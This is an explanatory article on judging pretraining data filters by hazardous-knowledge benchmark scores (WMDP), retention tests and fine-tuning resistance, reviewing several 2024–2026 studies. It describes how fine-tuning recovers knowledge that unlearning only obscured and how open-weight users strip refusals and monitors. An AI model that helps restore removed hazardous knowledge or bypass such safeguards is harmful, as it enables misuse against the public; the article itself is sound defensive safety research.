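# Judging filtered pretraining data by hazardous-knowledge scores

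## Why filters are judged by what a model no longer knows

Pretraining data filtering removes selected material from the text on which a developer first trains a language model. Some developers filter out biological, chemical or cyber text because they expect a model that never read about a dangerous procedure to be of little help with it. Researchers judge a filter by testing the finished model, since a corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, too many for anyone to read everything the filter removed and everything it left. They measure how badly the model answers questions on hazardous subjects, how well it has kept its harmless abilities, and how much further training it needs to learn the missing knowledge.

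A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over the pretraining corpus and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The model learns most of what it can recall about the world at this stage. Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. Developers use it to turn the raw model into an assistant, make it refuse certain requests, or adapt it to a particular line of work. It costs a small fraction of what pretraining costs, and anyone who has the weights can do it.

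It therefore matters who holds the weights. Some developers keep them on their own servers and sell access, which lets them monitor requests, block answers and withdraw a model that causes trouble. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, describes arbitrary modification by downstream users as the defining challenge of open-weight safety. Users who run the model themselves can leave out the monitors and fine-tune away the refusals, and the developer cannot recall their copies. In August 2025 the study estimated that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind closed ones, so a model similar to one that a company keeps on its servers may be available to download fairly soon.

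Removing hazardous text before training appeals to developers who release their models' weights because it leaves no hazardous knowledge in the weights to uncover. An attacker has to find the knowledge elsewhere and either train the model on it or include it in each prompt. The argument partly applies to closed models too, since users regularly find wordings that get past refusals and monitors, but closed developers have other defences.

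### A benchmark made for unlearning

The test that most of this research relies on was built for a different technique. Unlearning is further training that is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, and in 2024 its researchers lacked a public way to tell whether it worked on dangerous subjects. Developers' own tests were private and covered a few specific scenarios. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, filled the gap with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that cost more than $200,000 to develop. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, led the work, and academics and technical consultants in the three subject areas wrote the questions. (Readers will also come across a larger count. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, the web page that announced the set, gives 4,157.)

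| Part | Questions | Share of the set | What the questions follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 35% | the path from the idea for a biological agent to its making and testing |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 54% | the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to control of the machine |
| Chemistry | 408 | 11% | procurement, synthesis, purification, transport and use |

As the word "proxy" in its name indicates, the benchmark doesn't test the most dangerous knowledge directly, because a public list of truly dangerous facts would itself help attackers. Li and colleagues instead sorted knowledge into three levels and tested only the middle one. The bottom level is ordinary science, which a model should keep, and the top level is instructions for weapons. The middle level is expert material related to those instructions. In biology it is often a precursor, since someone who doesn't know the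 published research on a class of pathogens would struggle to go beyond it. In chemistry, where a single topic can range from harmless to very sensitive, they chose questions near the boundary. In cybersecurity they asked about components that an attack needs, and preferred those with mainly offensive uses.

At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality, and any question that an expert flagged as sensitive was dropped. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers reviewed the set against United States export rules.

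Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. A harmless question in the same form would be "Which part of an animal cell releases most of its usable energy? (A) the nucleus, (B) the mitochondrion, (C) the ribosome, (D) the cell membrane." Usually, the tester gives the model the question and options and checks which of the four letters it rates as most probable, without having it write an answer. A model that would decline to answer still assigns probabilities to the letters, so the score picks up knowledge that a refusal would hide. The score also partly reflects test-taking skill, since a model can sometimes pick the right option without knowing the subject.

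Li and colleagues claim less for the score than some later users do. They think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The claim about low scores depends on the public questions being good proxies for hazardous knowledge. To check this, they used 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive to publish. They tested one model, Zephyr-7B, before and after unlearning, and both times its accuracy on the withheld questions was close to its accuracy on the public ones. This is decent evidence that the public biology questions track knowledge of more sensitive facts of the same kind. But the test covered only one model and one unlearning method, and both sets of questions were multiple-choice, so they don't measure whether the model could assist with practical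 work.

The questions came with a forget corpus, a collection of texts on the hazardous subjects for use in unlearning. Its biology part includes the papers used to write the biology questions. Filtering researchers later used that part both to build filters and to test relearning, so the filter, the questions and the relearning attack can all draw on the same papers.

Ruining a model is an easy way to lower its score on hazardous questions. A network with random weights would score about 25% on WMDP and be useless. Unlearning researchers therefore pair WMDP with a test of harmless knowledge, usually MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. Like WMDP, it consists of four-option questions, and it covers 57 topics from law, history and philosophy to mathematics and biology. Because MMLU is so broad, overall accuracy on it is good for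 detecting general damage but can miss damage close to the target. When Li and colleagues applied their own unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, while accuracy on the virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing.

### How attention moved from unlearning to the data

Unlearning with that method, called RMU, looked promising but disappointed. RMU changes the weights so that hazardous text produces large, meaningless signals inside the network, while ordinary text produces nearly the same signals as before. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and the cyber score from 44.0% to 28.2%. RMU was close to success when judged only by the model's answers to hazardous and harmless questions.

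Li and colleagues themselves wrote that RMU, which altered only three layers of the network, perhaps obscures knowledge more than it removes it. When they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cyber part of the forget corpus, its cyber score recovered. They considered this outside their purpose, since a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning just before deploying the model. A company can't do this to copies that other people have already downloaded.

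Two papers from the autumn of 2024 gave evidence that unlearning can leave knowledge in a model's weights. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, restored most of the lost biology score by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the hazardous questions. If those examples could not have taught the model the answers, the answers must have been in the weights all along. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test on the same idea. For knowledge from pretraining, they recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every method that had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

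Li and colleagues had already mentioned filtering in 2024 but did not pursue it, partly because an adversary could restore the missing information by fine-tuning. That objection turned out to apply more strongly to unlearning, because fine-tuning an unlearned model seems only to recover knowledge the model still has. A model trained on filtered text would have to learn the information from scratch, which should take longer. In 2025 several groups set out to test this.

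Most of the evidence comes from three works. O'Brien and colleagues (August 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered and unfiltered text, then tested them on the biology part of WMDP, on tests with harmless content and under long fine-tuning. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, August 2025), a post from the AI company Anthropic, describes a filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares document filtering, which removes whole documents, with token filtering, which hides only the words or word pieces that concern the target.

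| Work | What the filter removes | Largest model | Test of the removed knowledge | Test by further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | dual-use biology | 6.9 billion weights | biology part of WMDP | yes |
| Chen and colleagues | text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | "medium", no figure given | WMDP | no |
| Rathi and Radford | medicine, as a stand-in | 1.8 billion weights | medical exams and medical text | yes |

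Rathi and Radford filtered medicine because they could not train models large enough to show any dangerous capability worth measuring. Medicine is a convenient substitute because it has plenty of text, established exams and a closely related field, biology, that the model should keep. Their results provide a good deal of evidence about how filtering works as a technique, but no direct evidence about WMDP. In their study, only the non-medical questions in MMLU still measure what the model should have kept, because the medical ones now measure what it should have lost.

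### The three measurements

The criterion for judging filters comes from this history and has three parts. First, a model trained on the filtered data should have a low hazardous-knowledge score, which is its accuracy on WMDP or a similar test. The floor is 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Second, its retention score should be unchanged, meaning that it does as well on harmless tests as a model trained on unfiltered data. Third, it should have high fine-tuning resistance, meaning that the removed knowledge returns only after a great deal of further training.

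Chen and colleagues state the first two as their aim in almost these terms. At the filter setting they preferred, WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on their harmless tests. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the model lost about a third of its lead over guessing, but the absolute drop is less than three percentage points. Anyone who compares filters by their headline figures needs to know which kind of reduction is being reported. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning resistance to future work, so their filter has been only partly tested against the criterion as O'Brien and colleagues apply it.

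The older pair of scores is still standard in unlearning research. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, compares a new unlearning method with RMU by how much each lowers WMDP accuracy and how well it preserves MMLU accuracy. The comparison means something different in filtering research. Unlearning researchers compare a model with an earlier state of itself, whereas filtering researchers compare two models trained separately from the start, which can differ for reasons unrelated to the hazardous text.

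Filters are judged by what a model knows, rather than by how it behaves when someone asks it for something harmful, partly because filtering seems to work better on knowledge. Other groups had filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text out of their training data, and after safety training some of their models resisted certain attacks less well than unfiltered ones. One explanation was that a model must be trained on examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this holds for propensities, such as rudeness or a readiness to comply, which don't require precise information. They suggest that scientific facts are different because a model can learn them only from the small share of documents that contain them. This hypothesis fits their own results.

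In their medical experiments, Rathi and Radford found that refusal training generalised better in models trained with token filtering than in the unfiltered model. This is evidence against the related worry that a model ignorant of a subject might fail to recognise requests it should refuse. One result with a harmless stand-in does not settle the question for weapons, but it weakens the case for training a model on hazardous text so that it learns what to refuse.

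### What developers disclose about their own filters

Developers mention filters far more often than they describe them. Rathi and Radford wrote at the start of 2026 that most leading laboratories use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, citing documents from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others. O'Brien and colleagues found that, as of August 2025, several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had publicly mentioned efforts to filter harmful content from pretraining data. None had given precise details of what it removed, how, how much, or how it judged the result.

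Anthropic's post from that month goes somewhat further. Chen and colleagues compare several ways of recognising harmful documents, name the one they chose, and give scores with and without the filter. But the scores come from pairs of models trained for the experiment, and the post does not link them to any model Anthropic has released.

Two companies may both say that they filter for biology when one has removed one in ten documents and the other one in 10,000. An outsider could not tell which was which from a low WMDP score on the released model, because later safety training can also lower the score. To show that filtering lowered the score, someone has to train a second model on the same corpus without the filter, and the developer has to publish both results for outsiders to compare them.

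## Choosing what to remove and building the filter

A developer who wants to filter a corpus has to decide what counts as hazardous and then find it among hundreds of millions of documents. Deciding what to remove is easiest when the data are already sorted. Researchers usually know which organism the biological sequences used to train protein and genome models came from, so they can filter by category. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of the genome model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives), and the makers of the protein model ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

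Web text has no such labels. A page about a virus may be a news story, a school lesson or a laboratory protocol, and the same protocol may help both a vaccine maker and an attacker. Some developers name only broad targets. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the language model Beam, lists personal data and "not safe for work" content, and leaves harm-specific detection for future work.

The three main studies of filtering had to be more specific, and each took its definition at least partly from existing test questions. O'Brien and colleagues used the biology part of WMDP as their target rather than trying to draw their own line between acceptable and unacceptable biology. Chen and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content, but tested their classifiers with WMDP questions. Rathi and Radford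 defined medicine mostly by the topics in three medical question sets. They included virology, human physiology and neurology, and left out psychiatry, public health and childcare.

### A blocklist with an optional second check

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter in two stages. The first uses little compute and checks every document, and the second more carefully checks the documents the first flags.

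The first stage is a blocklist. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extracted scientific terms that were unlikely to appear in general text from 15,231 papers in the biology part of the forget corpus. In a second pass, it checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. A term stayed on the list only if at least 40% of its occurrences, across the forget corpus and the general biology papers published alongside it, were in forget-corpus papers. This left 6,178 terms. A random sample of them includes "filoviruses" (the family of the Ebola virus) and "viral assembly", but also "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "vertebrate cells". The instructions to Llama excluded words that the pandemic had made common, such as "coronavirus", but "coronaviruses" still got onto the list.

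The strong filter removes any document with two or more blocklist terms. The second stage, which the strong filter skips, checks these documents again using ModernBERT-Large, a small language model designed for classifying text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned it on 198,184 labelled documents. The classifier splits a long document into chunks, gives each chunk a score between 0 and 1, and flags the document if any chunk scores above a threshold.

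Their weak filter uses the classifier only for annealing, the short last stage of pretraining on selected, higher-quality data. For the main stage, it uses only the blocklist, as the strong filter does. They also tried using the classifier in both stages, and made an extra-weak version with a much higher threshold.

| Filter | Main-stage documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
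| Strong: blocklist alone in both stages | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak: blocklist alone, then blocklist and classifier for annealing | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Extra weak: blocklist and classifier in both stages, threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

The weak filter's threshold is 0.0105, so it can remove a document that the classifier rates as almost certainly harmless. O'Brien and colleagues chose a value that removed about 5% of the annealing documents, and they say they preferred removing too much to missing something. The main-stage corpus has about 410 million documents, so the difference between removing 8.42% and 0.94% is roughly 30 million documents.

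The whole filtering procedure added less than 1% to the computation needed to train one model with 6.9 billion weights: 0.83% with the classifier in both stages, and 0.61% with the weak filter. About half of the 0.83% went to generating extra training examples for the classifier. Running the classifier over the corpus took less than a third, because the blocklist had already cleared more than nine in ten documents. Much of the computation is fixed, so filtering would add a smaller percentage for a developer training a larger model, or several models on the same corpus.

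### What the accuracy figures measure

Precision is the share of flagged documents that belong to the target. Recall is the share of target documents that the filter flags. Flagging every document gives perfect recall but poor precision, while flagging only the most obvious one gives the reverse. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high.

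O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on papers published with WMDP and on rewritten versions of those papers. Recall was 98.0% and precision 58.3%, for an F1 of 0.73. When they added web documents that Llama had labelled, recall barely changed, at 98.2%, but precision dropped to 44.0% and F1 to 0.61.

The 98% recall figure only shows how well the blocklist catches scientific papers, and rewrites of them, from the collection that supplied its terms. The added web documents couldn't reveal a miss, because they were labelled on the basis of the blocklist having flagged them. A forum post that explains the same technique in plain words might contain none of the terms, and the test would not detect the miss.

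Precision on web text is probably much lower than 44%, because it depends on how common the target is in the documents tested. Target documents made up 36% to 43% of the test sets, far more than in any web corpus. As a rough estimate of the real figure, Llama put around 11% of about 75,000 flagged web documents in the target category, although it was instructed to include borderline cases. If the sample is typical, nearly nine in ten of the web documents that the strong filter removed were harmless by Llama's standard. The extra-weak filter supports this estimate, since it removed about 11% of the main-stage documents that the blocklist had flagged, though its classifier was trained partly on the same labels.

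O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their false-positive rates are likely high. Even with the classifier's review, the filter removed an article about oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19 and an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. They did not measure accuracy on the actual corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work, and they give no accuracy figure for the ModernBERT classifier. They infer from the filtered models' low WMDP scores that the filter must have caught enough hazardous text. This inference is reasonable, but it holds only if WMDP is a fair, independent test of the filter.

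Low precision also seems to have made little difference to the hazardous-knowledge score. O'Brien and colleagues filtered each of the two training stages with either the blocklist alone or the blocklist and classifier together, and trained models with all four combinations. On 868 biology questions chosen to be hard to answer from the options alone, the filtered models scored between 34.0% and 36.8%, against 43.0% for the unfiltered model. Using the classifier in both stages gave 35.3%, and using it in neither gave 35.4%. The extra documents kept when the classifier was used evidently taught the models little that these questions test. The extra-weak filter would have been the most informative comparison, because it removed only about a ninth as many main-stage documents as the strong filter. O'Brien and colleagues released a model trained with this filter but did not include it in their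 table of filter results.

### Why the best classifier made a worse filter

Chen and colleagues compared a wider range of classifiers, six by their count, though some are variants of one another. The methods differ greatly in cost.

| Kind of classifier | How it recognises harmful text | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | A small language model trained on labelled examples | Moderate |
| Prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, applies the written constitution | Very high |
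| Holdout loss | Two versions of a large model are compared on how well they predict the text | Very high |
| FastText | Learned weights for words and word pairs | Orders of magnitude below the small model |
| Named entities | How densely names from a fixed list occur | Lowest |

For the holdout-loss method, Chen and colleagues made a "canary" model that specialised in harmful text, either by fine-tuning it on harmful documents or by putting examples in its prompt. If the canary predicts a new document much better than the ordinary model does, the document probably resembles the harmful text.

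The researchers had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. For the harmless examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. For the harmful ones, a version of the same model trained only to be helpful, and so unlikely to refuse, answered WMDP questions. The prompted classifier did best, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned classifier with 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so they used the fine-tuned classifier for the full scan. They also tried following it with the prompted classifier as a second step, or using it alongside the named-entity list.

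The named-entity list gave no consistent improvement. Adding the prompted classifier was worse than useless, since the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's WMDP score compared with no filtering. Chen and colleagues ended up using the fine-tuned classifier alone, with a threshold of 0.939. (This can't be compared with O'Brien and colleagues' 0.0105, because each classifier has its own scale, and Chen and colleagues don't say what share of the corpus their threshold removed.)

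They suggest two explanations. Real pretraining documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones, and the definition of harm may be too subtle to put into a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples. The first seems more important. Claude's answers to exam questions are short, tidy and about one thing, while web documents can be long, badly formatted and only partly about the subject. Telling Claude's answers to WMDP questions from its answers to MMLU questions is much easier than classifying web documents, so a lead of 0.02 on that task is weak evidence of which classifier will do better on the web.

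Even a realistic test wouldn't guarantee that the classifier with the higher F1 makes the better filter. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but they affect the finished model differently. Removing a harmless document by mistake usually does little harm because the corpus has many others like it, whereas leaving in a target document can teach the model what the developer wanted to keep out. F1 also counts every document equally, although one clear review article may teach a model more than a hundred passing mentions. Chen and colleagues read some of the flagged documents and found that they matched the intended content, but this checks only precision. To check recall, they would have had to read documents that the classifier had passed. Chance may also have contributed to the small rise in the WMDP score, since scores vary between separately trained models.

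Rathi and Radford found the opposite, that more accurate classifiers made better filters. They filtered the same corpus with each of several classifiers and trained models with up to 521 million weights on the results. Two features of their comparison probably explain the difference. First, part of their accuracy test used documents from FineWeb-Edu, the educational web pages on which they trained the language models, so the classifiers were tested on much the same kind of text as they filtered. Second, they set every threshold to flag exactly 20% of tokens, so no classifier could appear to be a better filter simply because it removed more. A developer can therefore reasonably use classifier accuracy to choose between filters, provided that the test documents come from the corpus and each filter removes the same amount.

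### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford wanted to avoid throwing away a whole document because of a few sentences. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical, so a document filter would remove as much non-medical text as medical text. It would also leave medical passages in the documents it passed, since only about 23% of the documents in the corpus had no medical tokens.

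Filtering tokens requires labels for individual tokens, which nobody has ready-made. Rathi and Radford got them from a sparse autoencoder, a tool for interpreting language models. Each layer of a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, and any one number usually has no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list from a much larger dictionary of patterns, using only a few for each token. Because so few are active at once, many of the patterns correspond to a recognisable subject, such as references to health information.

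Rathi and Radford used a published autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, with a dictionary of about 16,000 patterns. One Claude model described each pattern, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After the researchers dropped patterns whose descriptions fitted poorly, 600 medical ones remained. A token counted as medical if at least two of the 600 were very active on it (four standard deviations above their average). A neighbouring token also counted if at least one of the 600 was active on it at all, and the researchers repeated this step until no more tokens qualified. Spreading the label this way lets it cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" instead of just its last word. The researchers chose these settings mostly by looking at the results.

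Running a model with nine billion weights over a whole corpus takes a lot of compute, so Rathi and Radford used these labels only to train a smaller classifier. It combines two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, since whether "virus" is a medical word can depend on what comes before or after it. A linear formula then turns their combined output into a probability that the token is medical. The final version used models with 224 million weights, trained on suitable text, and reached an F1 of 0.894 on web text, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-Large, a larger general-purpose model. The document classifier had a higher F1, 0.941, but on a different task, and Rathi and Radford found that filtering tokens worked better than filtering documents.

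Once the classifier has marked the medical tokens, the developer can leave them out of training in two ways. With loss masking, the tokens stay in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict them. The sentences stay intact, which helps the model learn the harmless words around them, but the model still processes the medical words as context and may learn something about what they mean. With removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees the word, but the sentences have gaps. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, removal reduced medical knowledge far more than document filtering did. They measure this as a compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. The slowdown was more than 7,000 for removal and around 30 for document filtering.

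### How much labelling errors matter

The labels from the autoencoder are noisy, and the classifier disagrees with them on about 11% of tokens. To find out how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford added more by randomly flipping some of the classifier's labels before filtering. Some flips correct labels that were already wrong, so with a classifier that is 89% accurate, flipping one label in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%.

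Filtering was very sensitive to errors. The first additional errors sharply reduced the compute slowdown, and further errors had less and less effect. This makes sense if a model can learn a good deal from the small amount of text that slips through the filter.

A developer with a mediocre classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, which reduces misses but increases false positives. O'Brien and colleagues in effect did this when they set theirs at 0.0105. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. The aggressive filters removed nearly all the medical text and much of the harmless text, but left enough harmless text for larger models to learn from. The larger the model trained on aggressively filtered data, the closer it came to the goal of poor medical but good general performance. Aggressive filtering still made every model somewhat worse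 at everything, so it suits developers who have plenty of data and compute.

Experts on hazardous subjects can label documents but may not have time to mark individual words. In another experiment, Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, giving every token the label of the text around it. These filters were only slightly worse than the one trained on token labels. They also trained large classifiers on labels produced by much smaller ones. The large token classifier outperformed the small one that had labeled its training data, but the large document classifier did worse than its smaller counterpart.

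The noise experiment is limited because random flips scatter errors evenly over the corpus, whereas a real classifier tends to repeat the same mistake. It might miss most documents in a certain language, or most discussions that use informal vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, trained their ModernBERT classifier only on English text. A 5% error rate concentrated in one kind of document could leave a complete account of a subject in the corpus, while the same rate spread at random would leave only fragments. Rathi and Radford point to a related problem. Their classifier detects text that contains medical knowledge, but the aim is to find text that makes a model better at medicine, and some of that text may not look medical.

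### When the filter and the test share a source

A low hazardous-knowledge score is meant to show that the filter removed hazardous knowledge, but it could also mean that the filter removed only what the test covers. The two are hard to tell apart when the filter and the test are built from the same material.

O'Brien and colleagues' filter overlaps directly with the benchmark, since both their blocklist and their classifier come from the forget corpus, which includes the papers behind the WMDP biology questions. The filter therefore probably works best on the topics those questions cover, and its performance on a dangerous topic that Li and colleagues left out is unknown.

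Chen and colleagues reused WMDP in a different way. The harmful half of their classifier test consisted of answers to WMDP questions, and they later chose between complete filters partly by how far each lowered the WMDP score. Picking the best of several filters and thresholds on a test, then reporting its result on the same test, tends to overstate how well it works. The overlap doesn't guarantee a lower score, though, because the classifier that was best at spotting WMDP answers did not help to lower it.

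This matters because WMDP clearly doesn't match the hazard closely in places. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper on defending models against misuse, human raters reviewed 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. One of the 20 was "Which command is used to change the permissions of a file?" A developer who tuned a filter to minimize the cyber score would have a reason to delete ordinary Linux tutorials, which would improve the score without making the model any safer.

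One good reply to the charge of circularity is that the strong filter removed over 34 million documents from the main-stage corpus, about 1,400 for every paper in the forget corpus, so it can't have worked just by deleting the question writers' sources. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make the classifier less dependent on those papers by having Llama rewrite each one as a lecture, an article and an exam, and by adding Llama's labels for about 75,000 web documents.

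These measures help the filter recognise the target in different kinds of writing, but they don't make the target itself more independent. The rewrites still contain the same facts, and the multiple-choice exam versions bring the classifier's training material closer to the form of WMDP. The web documents do add new material, but O'Brien and colleagues chose the instructions for labelling them by how well they worked on held-out documents from the same labelled collection, and Llama labelled only documents that the blocklist had flagged. If a hazardous topic is missing from the forget corpus, the blocklist could miss documents about it, and Llama would then never label them.

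Medicine offers a partly independent check, because Rathi and Radford took their labels from patterns inside a language model rather than from the papers behind any benchmark. Some circularity remains, because the topics of their medical question sets largely determined what they counted as medicine. They also used the autoencoder method to clean the texts on which they measured prediction, so the filter and that measurement share a definition of a medical token. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which combines filtering with active suppression of knowledge during pretraining, has since also used medicine as a stand-in. It measures medical knowledge by how well a model predicts held-out articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

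Rathi and Radford's best evidence comes from HealthSearchQA, a set of health questions that people commonly type into search engines. It was not among the question sets they used to define medicine. Models trained with token filtering answered far fewer of these questions correctly than the unfiltered model did. Rathi and Radford report a tenfold drop in one place and a drop of up to twentyfold in another, with Claude Sonnet 4 judging the answers. This suggests that a filter built around exam topics can remove knowledge well beyond the exams. The result is encouraging for hazardous subjects too, but medicine is a large field with abundant text, and a filter for it may generalise more easily than one for a few rare techniques.

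A proper held-out test for hazardous knowledge would start with new questions, written from other sources by experts who had seen neither the forget corpus nor the filter. The developer would have to fix the filter and its threshold before seeing any results. The 122 sensitive biology questions that Li and colleagues withheld would be a useful first check, but they come from the same project as the public ones and probably reflect the same idea of what is dangerous. Holding out an entire topic would be a more demanding test. The WMDP biology questions cover six topics, so a developer could build the filter from papers on five and test the model on the sixth. Li and colleagues have not published which question came from which paper, so for now outsiders would have to sort the papers by topic themselves.

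New questions would still test only the finished model. To measure the filter's recall directly, experts would have to look for hazardous documents among those it let through. This is hard because such documents are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 of the documents that passed O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist was a target document. The corpus would still contain about 37,500 of them, more than the whole biology part of the forget corpus, but an expert who read 10,000 passed documents at random would expect to find just one. Reviewers could improve their odds by focusing on documents with exactly one blocklist term, which the filter passes, and by searching separately for informal or foreign-language accounts that the blocklist would miss.

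## Training models that differ only in their data

Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one is fair only if everything but their data is the same. O'Brien and colleagues gave all their models the architecture of Pythia, an earlier EleutherAI model, and used the same tokenizer, batch size and learning-rate schedule (which sets how strongly each batch of text changes the weights).

The amount of training is harder to keep equal because filtering makes the corpus smaller. A model trained on one pass through the remaining text would take fewer training steps and might do slightly worse at everything, including questions on hazardous subjects. Researchers can replace the removed text with other text, but then the two corpora differ in the added text as well as the removed text.

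### How to fill the gap

O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in the main stage and 50 billion in annealing. They trained the filtered models on the same total by repeating some of the filtered data. If the removed documents were of average length, the strong filter removed about 42 billion tokens of main-stage text, and they used roughly 9% of the rest twice. Repeating data is a cautious choice because it adds no new subject matter.

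For the weak filter's annealing data, though, they replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had then cleared, so that the data would contain about as much science as before. Without the replacements, a lower WMDP score might only reflect training on less science. But flagged documents are also the most likely to contain hazardous text that the classifier missed, and the replacements expose the model to more of these documents.

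Chen and colleagues drew their filtered dataset from a larger pool so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered one. The filtered model therefore trained on some documents that the unfiltered model did not. They matched the number of examples, not tokens, and they don't say how long an example is. If each example is a whole document, and harmful documents tend to be long, the filtered model trained on somewhat less text.

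Token filtering with loss masking requires no replacement data, because both models can process the same documents in the same order. The filtered model trains on the same harmless tokens as the unfiltered model, but on fewer tokens overall.

These choices suit slightly different questions. When the total number of tokens is equal, the filtered model trains on more harmless text than the unfiltered one, because harmless text replaces the hazardous text. That is the right comparison for a developer with a fixed budget who is choosing between the two corpora. A researcher who wants to know what the removed documents contributed would instead keep the harmless text the same for both models.

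### When the replacement text changes the scores

Scores can change a lot for reasons that have little to do with the removed subject. One of O'Brien and colleagues' tests of harmless abilities was LAMBADA, in which a model has to predict the last word of a passage. People can guess that word only if they have read the whole passage. Removing virology papers should hardly affect this ability, yet some of the filtered models did much better than the unfiltered one.

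| Main-stage filter | Annealing filter | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 47.08% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 47.29% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 48.86% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 51.81% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (the weak filter) | 54.05% |

Both models whose annealing data went through the classifier beat both models whose annealing data went through the blocklist alone. This suggests that the make-up of the annealing data, including the replacement documents, caused the difference. The weak filter is unlikely to have made the model better at following a passage by removing data.

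The size of the gain is also uncertain. In another table, O'Brien and colleagues report LAMBADA scores of 51.87% for the same unfiltered model and 54.10% for the weak-filter model, a gap of about two points instead of seven. They don't explain why the tables differ. LAMBADA seems to be unusually sensitive to a model's most recent training data, since a short round of extra training on multiple-choice questions raised both models' scores by 8 to 10 points.

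Over four general tests, the weak-filter model averaged 57.9% and the unfiltered model averaged 56.1%. LAMBADA accounts for about 95% of this apparent improvement, and the two models are within half a point of each other on each of the other three tests.

A third model would help separate the effect of removal from the effect of replacement. Researchers could remove the same number of documents at random, fill the gap with the same replacement text, and train on the result. If this model also gained on LAMBADA, the gain could not be credited to the filter. None of the three main studies reports such a control, probably because of the cost. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took five days to train on 128 Nvidia H100 chips (about 15,600 chip-hours), and their contract for all the pretraining runs came to $476,000. The cost also makes it hard to train each model several times to see how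 much scores vary by chance.

### The unfiltered model has to know the subject

Even a perfectly matched pair of models can't show a filter's effect if the unfiltered model also lacks the knowledge that WMDP tests. Both models will then get about the same score, near chance.

O'Brien and colleagues chose to train their models just long enough for the unfiltered one to pass 50% on the biology part of WMDP, and used the rest of their compute for filtering experiments. The unfiltered model finished at 52.8%, almost 28 points above guessing.

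They acknowledge that they also indirectly optimised for WMDP biology when choosing the annealing data. Half of the 50 billion tokens were web pages, 23% were academic papers, 7% came from Wikipedia, and most of the rest were worked instructions and questions. They modelled the mixture on the one used for OLMo 2, an open model, but increased the share of science. This was a sensible way to make the filter's effect visible, but it also gave the filter more to remove, and most of the annealing documents it removed were scientific papers. The same filter would probably cause a smaller drop in score for a developer whose corpus contains less science.

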